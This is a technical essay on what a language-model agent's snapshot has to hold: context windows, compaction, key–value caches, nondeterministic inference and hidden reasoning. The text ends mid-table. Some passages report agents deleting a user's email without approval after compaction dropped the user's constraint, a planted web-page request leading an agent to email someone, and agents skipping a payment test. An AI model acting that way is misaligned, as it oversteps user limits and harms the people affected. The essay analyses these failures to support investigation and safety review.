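# What counts as the state of a language-model agent for snapshot and restore

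## What a snapshot of an agent is for, and what makes it faithful

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model, running the commands the model outputs, and feeding the results back to it. Such agents write and repair software, operate websites and handle mail, and a single job can take hundreds of steps. The people who run them often want to save an agent partway through a job. A snapshot is a saved record of some or all of the agent's state at one moment, and restoring means rebuilding a running agent from that record.

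Existing tools can save an ordinary running program to disk. An agent is harder to save because its parts are in different places. The trained model is usually in another company's data centre, the conversation is a text record, the files are on a virtual machine, and some effects of the agent's actions, such as a sent message or a placed order, are on computers its operator doesn't control. Which of these parts belong in the snapshot depends on how the agent works.

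### The agent loop

The program around the model is called the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as the external system that decides, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored and how the agent recovers from failures. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) treats an agent as consisting of a model and a harness.

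*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's computer. The harness first assembles a text containing general instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools (one of which runs shell commands), a description of which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder, and finally the user's request. Software then converts the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model produces new tokens in reply.

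The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to print a file. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the request and the tool's output to the text, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message.

Codex sends the entire history again on every call, so the text record on the user's machine can be complete. OpenAI's interface has an option to refer to an earlier response by its identifier, but Codex doesn't use it, partly so that OpenAI need not store the conversations of customers who have asked it not to. If a harness relied on the identifier, part of the agent's state would be on the provider's server, and a snapshot of the user's machine would miss it.

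The text can't grow forever, because a model can handle only a limited number of tokens in one call, input and output combined. Once the count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items, which is called compaction. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks for the same overflow at the end of each cycle, after collecting the tool's result.

So there are several candidates for what a snapshot should hold:

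- The context window is the sequence of tokens the model reads on a given call.
- Hidden reasoning is what the model works out before acting and the visible transcript does not show; Codex receives it in encrypted form and sends it back with the next call.
- A memory store is a set of files or a database, kept outside the context window, from which text can return to later contexts.
- The sandbox is the container or virtual machine in which the agent's commands run, with its files, installed packages and running programs.
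- The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns input into output.
- The harness has its own code, prompts and tool definitions, and its own rule for when to compact.

Whatever a restore does not bring back, if the agent depends on it or has changed it, belongs to the outside world.

In an invented example, a small company has a coding agent repair the checkout page of its web shop. At step 9 the agent writes "payment test is flaky, skip it if it blocks the build" in a memory file, which it keeps in the sandbox but outside the project folder. At step 15 it starts a web server in the background so it can load the page. At step 22 it emails the database administrator to ask for a new column. At step 34 the context fills up, and the harness replaces the first thirty steps with a ten-line plain-text summary. The summary includes "asked the administrator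 for a new column" but not the reason for the request, and it omits the note about the payment test. The company takes its snapshot at step 40.

This agent's harness runs on a different machine from its sandbox. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on saving and restoring agent sandboxes, reports that it is common both to run the harness inside the sandbox and to run it outside and send commands in.

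### State as whatever settles the future

Researchers in control theory and automata theory asked what counts as a system's state long before anyone built language-model agents. *On state-space representations of general discrete-time dynamical systems* (Rojas and Wachel, 2022) gives the engineer Rudolf Kalman's definition: the state at a given time is the smallest set of values that, together with all later inputs, is enough to predict the system's behavior from then on.

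A system's state can be defined using only its inputs and outputs. Two input histories leave the system in the same state if the same further inputs, whatever they are, always produce the same outputs afterward. This relation is called Nerode equivalence. A state is then a class of histories that are interchangeable as far as future outputs go. Rojas and Wachel prove that every deterministic system has a description of this kind, provided its outputs don't depend on later inputs and its rules don't change with time. They also prove that any other valid description of the system's states maps onto this one, so no coarser description would do.

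Agents are not deterministic. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, and the same context can lead to one command today and a different one in the next run. The definition therefore has to compare probabilities. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, count two pasts as the same state when they give the same distribution of future outputs, given the future inputs. Applied to an agent, with X for the contents of a snapshot taken at time t, this means that X is the state, or at least contains it, if

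P(future outputs | X, future inputs) = P(future outputs | full history, future inputs)

If a person who has only the snapshot would calculate the same probabilities for everything the agent might do next as a person who has a record of everything that ever happened to the agent, the rest of the history adds nothing to the prediction. Statisticians call such a snapshot sufficient.

A snapshot is faithful if, over repeated runs, the restored agent behaves as the original would have from that moment. The restored agent doesn't have to do what the original actually did, since the web-shop agent, run twice from step 40 with nothing missing from its state, might well repair the page in two different ways.

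A sufficient snapshot also need not be the smallest one. A copy of everything would satisfy the equation, and saving too much does no harm apart from the extra resources it uses. Deciding what one can leave out is harder.

The most recent part of an agent's transcript may not be enough to restore the agent. Barnett and Crutchfield illustrate this with a simple device that reads a stream of zeros and ones and tracks whether the number of ones since the last zero is even or odd. When the number is even, the device copies its input to its output, and when it is odd, it outputs a zero or a one at random. Its state is a single bit, and saving that bit is enough to restart the device exactly. But no fixed length of recent log is always enough to recover the bit, even if the log includes both inputs and outputs, because a long run of ones in both the input and the output leaves the count ambiguous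 until a zero appears.

Barnett and Crutchfield assume processes whose statistics stay the same over time, which is hardly true of an agent working through one job, so their definition carries over, but not every theorem they prove with it. An agent's inputs also depend on its outputs. For example, a reply of "message delivered" shows that the agent has just sent a message. The future inputs should therefore stand for a fixed way the surroundings respond to whatever the agent does, and this must be the same on both sides of the equation.

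### What counts as an input

The equation does not specify where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Barnett and Crutchfield acknowledge that the analyst chooses which part of the whole process to call input. For agents, that choice changes what a snapshot must hold.

At step 41, the web-shop agent requests the checkout page from its background server. There are two ways to reproduce the reply after a restore. If the server counts as part of the agent, the snapshot must include the server's memory, and the restored server produces the reply itself. If the reply counts as an input, a recording from the original run supplies it when the restored agent makes the request. Both methods work for that one request. The recording takes much less storage, but it covers only the requests that the original agent made. If the restored agent requests the shopping cart instead, the recording has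 no reply for it, and this can happen within a step or two when the model samples its tokens at random.

The same choice applies to the model. The weights are part of the state if the replay runs a live model, but not if it uses recorded model outputs, which it treats as one more input. Wu, Chang and colleagues ran their recovery experiments both ways because a live model may detect that something is missing from its sandbox and repair it, which makes it hard to tell what the snapshot lacked.

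*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the line between what a restore brings back and what it leaves alone the recovery boundary. A restore returns everything inside the boundary to its saved condition. Parts of the agent outside it may continue as they are, restart from an earlier point, or be restored from another source. A restore does not change mailboxes, payment systems or remote databases. The paper also defines each event as an operation plus the chance factors that determined its outcome, such as the language model's random sampling or a remote service's reply.

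They examined twelve systems and found that the boundary is typically drawn around one of three things: the framework's own record of messages and progress, the project's files, or a whole virtual machine. The example of the web-shop agent at step 40 shows how much the choice of boundary matters in four of these systems. LangGraph is a framework for building agents, Cline is a coding agent that works inside a code editor, Hermes is a general-purpose agent, and E2B provides sandboxes in the cloud.

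| System | What it restores | Summarized context | Memory note | Background server | Sent email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, results and pending steps | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cline | Project files, task history, or both | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hermes | Project files; also undoes the latest conversation turn | Latest turn only | No | No | No |
| E2B | The sandbox's files and memory, with running programs | No | Yes | Yes | No |

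E2B gets a "no" for context because the harness in this example runs outside the sandbox; if it ran inside, the entry would be "yes". LangGraph and E2B each save state that the other misses. An operator could use both, but the two snapshots might come from different moments and be inconsistent, and no product on the list can unsend the email.

### Resuming, undoing and investigating

Wu, Chang and colleagues list several reasons to save an agent. Machines crash, and cloud companies rent out spare machines cheaply but take them back at short notice. Some training methods start many runs from a shared midpoint, and saving the agent there avoids redoing the first half for each run. An operator may also want to go back to a known-good state after the agent has done something destructive, whether or not an attacker tricked it into doing so.

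All but the last of these involve resuming the agent, once or many times, and sufficiency is the right standard for that. If the company's machine crashes just after step 40, it doesn't matter how the agent got to step 40, as long as it continues as it would have without the crash.

Undoing a mistake requires the same standard, applied to an earlier moment. Suppose the agent deletes a folder at step 43 that it should have left alone. The operator restores the snapshot from step 40, which should bring back the folder and an agent that behaves as the original would have from that step. The history before step 40 matters only insofar as it still affects what comes next. The snapshot must have been taken before the damage, but going back too far can cause other problems. If the agent emailed the administrator after step 20, restoring it to step 20 would remove its record of the email, which the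 administrator would still have.

A faithful snapshot may not be enough for an investigation. Suppose the administrator complains, and the company wants to know why the agent wrote to him. The user's instructions may have called for it, or a stranger may have planted the request on a web page that the agent fetched at step 20. By step 40, the harness has compacted either history into the same line of summary. If the page left no other trace, the two histories lead to identical snapshots and identical futures. The snapshot is then perfectly faithful, but the company can't tell from it whether the request came from the user or the stranger.

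Better engineering would not fix this, because it follows from the definition. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) work with states of the same kind, which they call causal states, and show that the past and the future are independent once the state is known. They write that causal states "record every difference (about the past) that makes a difference (to the future)". Such a state leaves out differences that no longer matter to the future, so it stands for a set of histories and doesn't indicate which one took place.

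An investigator therefore needs a record of the past that survives compaction, which the other two uses don't require. A full log of the model's inputs and outputs would work, but a snapshot from step 21 is better, if one exists. The web page was still in the context at that step, and therefore part of the state, so the investigator can restore the agent with and without the page and see whether it sends the email.

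Retention settings tend to reflect one purpose or the other. By default, Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and 500 megabytes in total, according to Wu, Li and colleagues, whereas LangGraph sets no default limit. Twenty checkpoints are probably enough for a programmer who wants to undo this morning's edits, but investigators who start a month later may find that none remain from the day they need.

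### The restore trial

An experimenter can test whether a part belongs in the snapshot by running a restore trial. She takes the fullest snapshot available and makes a second copy with that part removed. She then continues the agent many times from each copy and compares how often a chosen action occurs. She needs many runs because the model's sampling would make two single runs differ even if the copies were identical.

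Take the memory note in the web-shop example. The full snapshot includes the memory file and the reduced one does not. The action of interest is that the agent switches off the payment test at some point in the next twenty steps. In these invented figures, it does so in 30 of 100 runs from the full snapshot and in 12 of 100 runs from the reduced one. The difference is 18 percentage points, and its standard error is

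√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.056

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, on either side of the difference, so it runs from about 7 to about 29 points. Zero is well outside that range, so the memory file affects the agent's behavior, and a snapshot without it is not faithful. A safety reviewer who tested only the reduced copy would have estimated the rate at 12%, but the estimate from the fuller copy is closer to 30%.

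Each run needs a fresh copy of the sandbox, or it will start with files left by earlier runs. Both groups must get their tool replies the same way, either live or recorded. Outgoing mail must go to a dummy mailbox, or the administrator could receive a couple of hundred messages.

Wu, Chang and colleagues ran the closest published experiment. They took 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, that their agent had solved in a clean run, and caused one failure at a random point in each. They then compared a run without a failure to three ways of recovering: from the chat history alone, from the chat history and the files, and by starting over. The agent failed most of the tasks when it recovered from the chat history, with or without the files. But they counted only solved tasks, which measures whether a snapshot is good enough to finish the job. Unchanged behavior is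 a stricter requirement, because an agent could repair the checkout page and still switch off the payment test along the way.

A trial that finds no difference is weaker evidence than it may seem. Had the counts been 30 and 27, the interval would have run from about −10 to about +16 points, so the memory file could have had no effect or a substantial one. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many runs. Rare actions are even harder to detect. If the agent does something disastrous in one run out of a thousand, a hundred runs will miss it about nine times in ten. A trial also measures only the action that somebody thought to count, while the equation covers everything the agent might do. Agents restored from two snapshots might behave alike in the payment test but handle email differently.

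The comparison also can't detect anything that both snapshots omit, however many runs it includes, because the fuller snapshot is only a reference. Suppose that neither copy includes the background server. In all two hundred runs, the agent then resumes with a server that doesn't respond, and its reaction to that is part of the results for both groups. The comparison still isolates the effect of the memory file under those conditions, but it doesn't measure the effect of omitting the server. Even the 30% may not be close to the rate for the uninterrupted agent, which ran only once. Wu, Chang and colleagues could compare against runs without a failure because their tasks take minutes and can restart from the beginning. That is much harder to arrange for a job that has already sent real mail.

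## The context window and the cache computed from it

On each call, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, using only its weights and the tokens in its context window. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, writes this as a recursion. The software picks a token according to the model's probabilities and appends it to the context. If the context exceeds the model's limit of T tokens, only the last T remain. Older tokens don't enter the next calculation, so while the model is only producing text, the context fits the definition of a state.

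The context is therefore an obvious thing to save, but it is easy to save inaccurately because the conversation a tool stores often differs from the tokens the model read.

### From chat log to token sequence

The model reads an agent's run as one long sequence of tokens. A chat template, a short formatting program supplied with the model, produces this sequence from the list of messages that a chat window displays. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, write this step as x = C(s), where s is the record of the user's request, the agent's actions and their results, and C is the template, which also inserts the system prompt (the operator's general instructions to the model) and the tool definitions. According to the review *Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026), the sequence can also contain text from memory stores, the agent's working notes and the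 output of subordinate agents.

A saved log usually contains something like s, but the model's behavior depends on x. Suppose the web-shop agent reaches step 12 on Monday, and the company updates the system prompt and then restores the agent from its chat log on Tuesday. The details below are invented, but each kind of difference is common.

| Part of the input | Saved chat log | What the model read on Monday |
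|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Absent; the harness adds the current version | Monday's version, which had no rule about skipping tests |
| Tool definitions | Absent | Descriptions of six tools |
| User's request | "Repair the checkout page" | The same words, between markers for the start and end of the user's turn |
| Test output from step 11 | All 3,000 lines | The first and last 200 lines, with a note that the rest is missing |
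| Reminder from the harness | Absent | "You have changed files since the last test run" |

Tuesday's agent reads a rule that Monday's agent never had, sees 2,600 extra lines of test output, and gets no reminder. Any of these differences could change its next command. If line 1,500 of the test output contains a warning, an investigator reading the log could also wrongly conclude that the agent saw the warning and ignored it, when the harness had cut that line.

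Harnesses insert messages that neither the user nor the model wrote. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents had to replicate research papers. Whenever the model replied without requesting a tool, the harness inserted a message instructing it to take the next step and noting that it had plenty of time left. A restored agent that lacked those messages might well stop early.

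Saving an exact copy of the text may not be enough to restore the model's input, because the same text can correspond to more than one token sequence. A model might produce "checkout" as two tokens, "check" and "out", even though the tokenizer would encode the word as one. If a restore tokenizes the saved text again, the model gets a slightly different input.

It is therefore safest to save the exact tokens the model received and produced on each call. At four bytes per token, 100,000 tokens take up only 400 kilobytes. But companies that host models usually accept structured messages and apply the chat template on their own servers, so their customers never see the tokens. Those customers can save the exact request, including the system prompt and tool definitions, but they have to trust that the provider will render it the same way when they restore the agent.

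### Compaction and context editing

In the simplest kind of agent, the harness only ever adds to the context. The latest sequence then begins with every earlier one, and a single copy from the end of the job shows what the model read at each step. Compaction breaks this pattern. Salle and colleagues implemented five versions of it in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. The standard version works as follows:

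1. After each of the model's turns, the harness compares the number of tokens in use with a threshold.
2. When the count reaches the threshold, the harness adds a message asking the model to summarize its work so far.
3. The model writes the summary.
4. The harness discards the old context and starts a new one, which contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

Salle and colleagues put the usual threshold for compaction at 90 to 95% of the window. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agent systems often compact much earlier, because models become less accurate as the context grows, even when the relevant information is still in it. Compaction typically removes 90 to 99% of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and what the model keeps can vary from run to run.

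Because of that variation, a full log of the earlier steps can't replace the summary. If the company restores the web-shop agent from step 33, the agent will compact its context again at step 34, and the new summary might mention the payment test or leave out the email to the administrator. That would be a faithful continuation from step 33, but it would not reproduce the agent of step 40, which had the original summary in its context.

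Context editing removes selected parts of the context and leaves the rest in place. In one version that Salle and colleagues tested, the harness works backward through the history after every turn and keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output. If clearing the older outputs would free at least 20,000 tokens, it replaces them with the placeholder "[Old tool result content cleared]" but keeps each tool's name and arguments. Anthropic offers compaction and similar editing on its own servers. When the provider does the editing, the operator's log may still contain a test output that the model can no longer read.

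Some models edit their own context. Liu and colleagues trained the StateLM models to do this using tools. To answer a question about a long document, StateLM searches an index, loads a passage, and writes the important facts in a notebook outside the context. It then uses a tool called deleteContext to replace the passage, and the message in which it wrote the note, with short stubs. StateLM models correctly answered up to 52% of the research questions in BrowseComp-Plus, compared with about 5% for ordinary models, which is a practical reason to build agents this way. A snapshot of such an agent needs the notebook as well as the context.

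During reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues save a copy of StateLM's context each time the model edits it. The same rule would suit an operator who wants a complete record, because the context only grows between edits. The copy from just before an edit therefore contains everything the model read since the previous edit.

As with the email to the administrator, a snapshot taken after compaction can be faithful and still not show why the agent acted as it did. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that a prose summary erases the record of where the agent's earlier reasoning came from, and that nobody can detect the summary's errors from the compacted context alone.

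*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents errors of this kind in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some commands timed out after printing only part of their output. The summaries recorded this partial output as confirmed results, and later sessions relied on those results without checking them. A faithful snapshot of one of those later sessions has to include the false result, because the agent acts on it. An investigator needs the context from before the compaction to find out that the result is false.

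### What summaries lose

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could cause this kind of failure. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletions.

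The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterward it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary omitted the user's constraint in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those. It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the constraint.

The counts of 0 and 30 come from different phases of the same sessions, and only the later phase followed the message to continue, so that message may account for some of the difference. To avoid this problem, Wang and colleagues made a second comparison, in which they restarted the agent from the same summaries and mailboxes but repeated the constraint in the first user message. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. What the summaries added may have contributed to the remaining 13. In one session that the paper prints, the summary changed the task from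 suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam.

Tests of a restored agent can mislead if its context differs from that of the agent in service. If a safety reviewer rebuilt the mail agent from its full log, the constraint would be back in its context. She might then measure a deletion rate near zero, while the agent in service, which has only the summary, deletes mail in about a third of its sessions.

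Wang and colleagues also measured how often summaries lose such constraints in general. They wrote 15 constraints and inserted them one at a time into long records of chats, tool use and web research, with 50 records of each kind. Several compactors then shortened each record, and another language model judged whether the constraint was still there. On average, 17% of the constraints survived. The results varied widely even for a single compactor. GPT-5.4-mini retained 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. Retention was higher for shorter records, reaching about 90% on the tool-use records when they were 10,000 tokens long instead of 100,000.

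The 17% figure probably overstates the problem for current coding agents, because the constraint was usually in the first message, the chat records consisted of more than a hundred separate conversations joined together, and most of the compactors were small open-weight models. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that 81% of the users' 269 constraints survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped only 6% of the instructions about which features to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

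Repeated compaction makes the losses worse, because each summary builds on the one before. Salle and colleagues told agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch without copying the original, deriving their version from it, or using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of these three rules, the tenth 1.9, and the thirtieth almost 2.7, although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than the older GPT-5.3-Codex, so later models may do better still.

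Little of this is visible in task scores. For the two models with the largest context windows, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores hardly depended on how often the context was compacted. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the files the agents had written. An agent can reread its code to see how far it got, but a rule from the first message may not be in any file. Lost progress is easier to notice. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes successful runs, compacts their context partway through, and has agents continue from there. When the summary had lost information or progress, the agents often repeated work until their budget ran out.

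Wang and colleagues propose keeping constraints out of the summary. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any constraint to a separate list, which the harness adds to the context after compaction. Over 90% of the constraints then survived. With such a design, the snapshot also has to include the list.

Salle and colleagues had the harness write the complete history to a file before each compaction and give the agent the file's location. This did not improve task scores, but it would preserve the record that the summary replaces, which an investigator could use.

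### The cache as a function of the tokens

The server that runs the model holds another possible part of the agent's state, the key–value cache. Almost all current language models are transformers, which process tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token, both lists of numbers. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on this token, and the value is what they take from it. The server stores the keys and values in the cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

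In an ordinary decoder-only transformer, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Write h(i, ℓ) for the list of numbers that represents token i after layer ℓ, and k(i, ℓ) and v(i, ℓ) for its key and value in that layer. The calculation is then

h(i, 0) = E(token i, position i)

k(i, ℓ) = K_ℓ(h(i, ℓ−1)),  v(i, ℓ) = V_ℓ(h(i, ℓ−1))

h(i, ℓ) = B_ℓ(h(i, ℓ−1); k(1, ℓ), v(1, ℓ), …, k(i, ℓ), v(i, ℓ))

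The weights determine the functions E, K_ℓ, V_ℓ and B_ℓ, which stay the same from call to call.

At the bottom of the stack, h(i, 0) depends only on token i and its position. Suppose that after some layer, the representation of every token depends only on that token, the tokens before it, and the weights. The next layer computes its keys and values from these representations, so they depend on nothing else either. The next representation of token i combines the keys and values of tokens 1 to i, and therefore depends only on tokens 1 to i and the weights. By induction, this holds for every layer. The whole cache is a function of the tokens and the weights, so

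P(future outputs | tokens, weights, cache) = P(future outputs | tokens, weights)

A snapshot that contains the tokens and identifies the weights can leave out the cache, because the server can compute it again.

Pakniyat proves the same result and adds that a new token leaves existing cache entries unchanged, so a server can extend the cache one token at a time. The proof also shows that the cache can serve as the state, because the old cache and the new token are enough to compute the next probabilities.

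The tokens are much smaller than the cache. GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model that Pakniyat uses as an example, has 12 layers, each of which stores a key and a value of 768 numbers apiece for every token. That makes 12 × 2 × 768 = 18,432 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache for its full window of 1,024 tokens takes up about 38 megabytes, while the tokens themselves fit in 2 kilobytes. People can also read the tokens. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, rates caches and other internal storage as harder to inspect and edit than stored text. The main reason to save a cache is speed, since the server doesn't have to reprocess a long context.

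Reuse of an existing cache is exact only up to the first token that differs, because each entry depends on all the tokens before it. If the harness replaces an old test output with a placeholder, the server has to recompute the cache from the placeholder onward. Once it has done so, nothing of the deleted output remains in the cache.

### When the cache contains more than the text

The proof covers adding tokens at the end, but not removing tokens from the beginning or middle of the cache while keeping the later entries unchanged. Servers may do this to save memory without recomputing anything, and Han and colleagues treat cache eviction as its own research area.

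In a model with two layers and a context of three tokens, A, B and C, the first-layer key for C depends only on C and its position. The second-layer key for C also depends on A and B, because the model computes it from the first layer's output for C, which draws on all three tokens. If the server deletes the cache entries for A and keeps those for B and C, the cached second-layer key for C still depends on A. If someone instead restores the agent from the remaining text, B and C, the server computes that key without A and gets a different result.

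In the web-shop example, A could be the web page in which a stranger planted a request. The page might be gone from both the window and the saved text, but the cache entries for the agent's later reasoning were computed while it was still there, and they would continue to influence what the agent does. A snapshot of the visible text would then not be enough, and the operator would have to save either the cache or all the tokens, including the deleted ones, with a record of when the server deleted each.

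The derivation proves that such traces can exist, but not that they are large enough to matter. A restore trial could measure their effect by continuing the agent from the original cache in one group of runs and from a recomputed cache in the other.

Servers also compress caches through quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. If the rounding follows a fixed rule, the tokens still determine the result, but the order of processing can now matter. Suppose the server computes the keys and values for a long prompt in one pass at full precision and rounds them only when it stores them. The model then uses the rounded numbers to generate tokens. After a restore, those tokens are part of the prompt, so the server may compute their cache entries from the unrounded numbers instead. An exact restore therefore requires saving the compressed cache or repeating the same sequence of calculations.

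Cached and recomputed results can differ slightly even without compression. Pakniyat describes them as identical to the last bit, which is true mathematically but not always on real hardware. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested requests one at a time and found that the output could depend on whether the server reused a cached prefix or recomputed it. Reusing the prefix changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which can change the order in which it adds numbers. Quantization made the differences larger.

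### Why temperature 0 may not repeat

The order of additions can change the result because computers round after each one. With ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The differences inside a language model are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher.

Temperature controls how much randomness the software allows when it picks tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same output. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which the same prompt, sent 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model at temperature 0, produced 80 different completions. The completions were identical for the first 102 tokens and then began to diverge.

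Thinking Machines Lab found that the same request can give different results mainly because servers process requests from many users in batches of varying size, rather than because the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, as was commonly thought. The order in which the server's routines add numbers depends partly on the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins. The result therefore depends on how busy the server is. When the lab used batch-invariant routines, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

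This repeatability slows inference, and later work has tried to reduce the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the new routines into SGLang, a widely used program for running models, with an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 62% in the original. SGLang also lets users fix the random seed for each request, so that outputs can repeat at temperatures above 0. *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that the SGLang team measured speed with prefix caching turned off, so the slowdown is less clear for agents, which send the same long prefix repeatedly.

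Making one request's output repeatable can also slow other users' requests. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), a new request joins a batch of ten. If none of the requests needs repeatable output, the server's total output rises by about 10%, to 931 tokens per second. If the new one does, the whole batch has to run on slower routines, and the server produces only about 415 tokens per second. *LLM-42* instead has the server generate tokens the fast way, check the ones that must be repeatable, and go back if the check fails. *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch to a fixed size during token generation, which lets the server keep most of its fast routines. *LLM-42* reports that, as of January 2026, repeatable inference was largely confined to debugging and verification.

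These differences grow over an agent run. One changed token can lead to a different command, after which the files, tool results and context all differ. A snapshot can still be faithful, because the original agent was subject to the same variation.

The load on the test server can still distort the result. If the company restores its agent at temperature 0 on an idle machine, the batch size may never change, and a hundred runs could all give the same completion. On a busy server, the same snapshot could produce dozens of different completions, including some that skip the payment test. The company needs to test under a realistic load to estimate how often the agent skips it. Even a perfect snapshot may not reproduce Monday's output tokens, so the company should use the ones it recorded at the time to establish what the agent did that day.

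## Hidden reasoning: what the saved transcript leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. This reasoning is made of tokens, like the rest of the output, and can be included in the model's input on later calls. A log of messages, tool calls and results often omits it, so the log can be missing part of the model's next input even when every line is accurate.

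People use "hidden reasoning" for three different things:

- Withheld reasoning is text that the model generated but the provider doesn't show, or shows only as a summary.
- Dropped reasoning is text that was in the context during one turn of the conversation and is absent from later ones.
- Unspoken computation happens in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another, and never becomes text.

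Hidden reasoning is part of the agent's state whenever the model will read it again. In the web-shop example, suppose that at step 37 the agent searches the project for the name of an old discount table. It reasons that the table looks unused but that the monthly accounts probably depend on it, so it decides to leave the table alone. The transcript contains only the search and its result. At step 42 the table gets in the way of the repair. An agent restored from the transcript has to decide again whether to keep the table, and it may delete it.

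### What the providers return

Developers who use OpenAI's API never receive the reasoning text. They get a reasoning item and a count of the tokens the model used for reasoning, which can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Unless OpenAI stores the conversation, the item's contents arrive encrypted, and the harness sends them back with the next request so that the server can restore the reasoning to the model's context. For some models, developers can get a readable summary, but only if they request it.

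Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, describes a similar arrangement. Claude's reasoning arrives in a thinking block with two main fields. One contains a summary or, by default on the newer models, nothing. The other, the signature, contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the harness sends the block back, the server decrypts the signature and reconstructs the original text. The server ignores anything a developer has written in the empty summary field. No setting now returns the raw reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary.

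Anthropic may redact some of Claude's reasoning for safety, in which case it arrives in a separate kind of block that contains encrypted data and no readable text. A harness that saves only the blocks labeled "thinking" loses the redacted ones without warning. Blocks with an empty summary are also easy to lose because they look safe to delete.

Google's counterpart is the thought signature, which comes attached to the model's tool calls. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, the first tool call in every step of the current turn must carry its signature, and a request to a Gemini 3 model fails if one is missing. If the model makes two calls at once, the harness must send back both calls and then both results, because alternating them causes an error, according to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*. Google Cloud provides a placeholder signature for conversations that began on a model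 without signatures, but recommends it only as a last resort because the model performs worse with it, so the real signature evidently carries something that the model uses.

In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes an agent that crashed in this way. Google's agent development kit had saved the session to a database, apparently without the signatures. The next request failed when the history was reloaded, which made the problem easy to notice. The diagnosis is the user's own, but the failure is what one would expect from Google's rules.

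### Which reasoning the model reads again

A reasoning item can be in the saved history, and even in the request, without reaching the model. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 read only the current turn's reasoning by default, while the GPT-5.6 models also read whatever is available from earlier turns. Developers can choose between these settings on models that support both. Under the current-turn setting, the server leaves older items out of the context even if they are in the request. The response includes the setting that was in effect, and a snapshot should record it.

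Anthropic's Opus models since 4.5, Sonnet models since 4.6, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns. On older models, the server removes reasoning from before the current turn.

In Anthropic's usage, a turn includes every tool call and result until the model completes its response, so one turn could contain dozens of the web-shop agent's steps. The two rules then have the same effect until the user writes again. If she adds "Please check the shopping cart too" at step 45, the reasoning about the discount table disappears from an older model's context, although the conclusion may still matter.

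Dropped reasoning is no longer part of the agent's state, so a faithful snapshot from step 46 must leave it out of the context. If the company archived the reasoning items and restored the agent under a setting that brings all of them back, the restored agent would have a reason to spare the table, unlike the original at that step. An investigator may still want the dropped items, because they influenced earlier steps.

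### When the provider rejects or removes the reasoning

As of late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both set conditions on the return of encrypted reasoning. The table compares GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on November 9, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

| Change between saving and restoring | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| New messages at the end | Reasoning stays | Reasoning stays |
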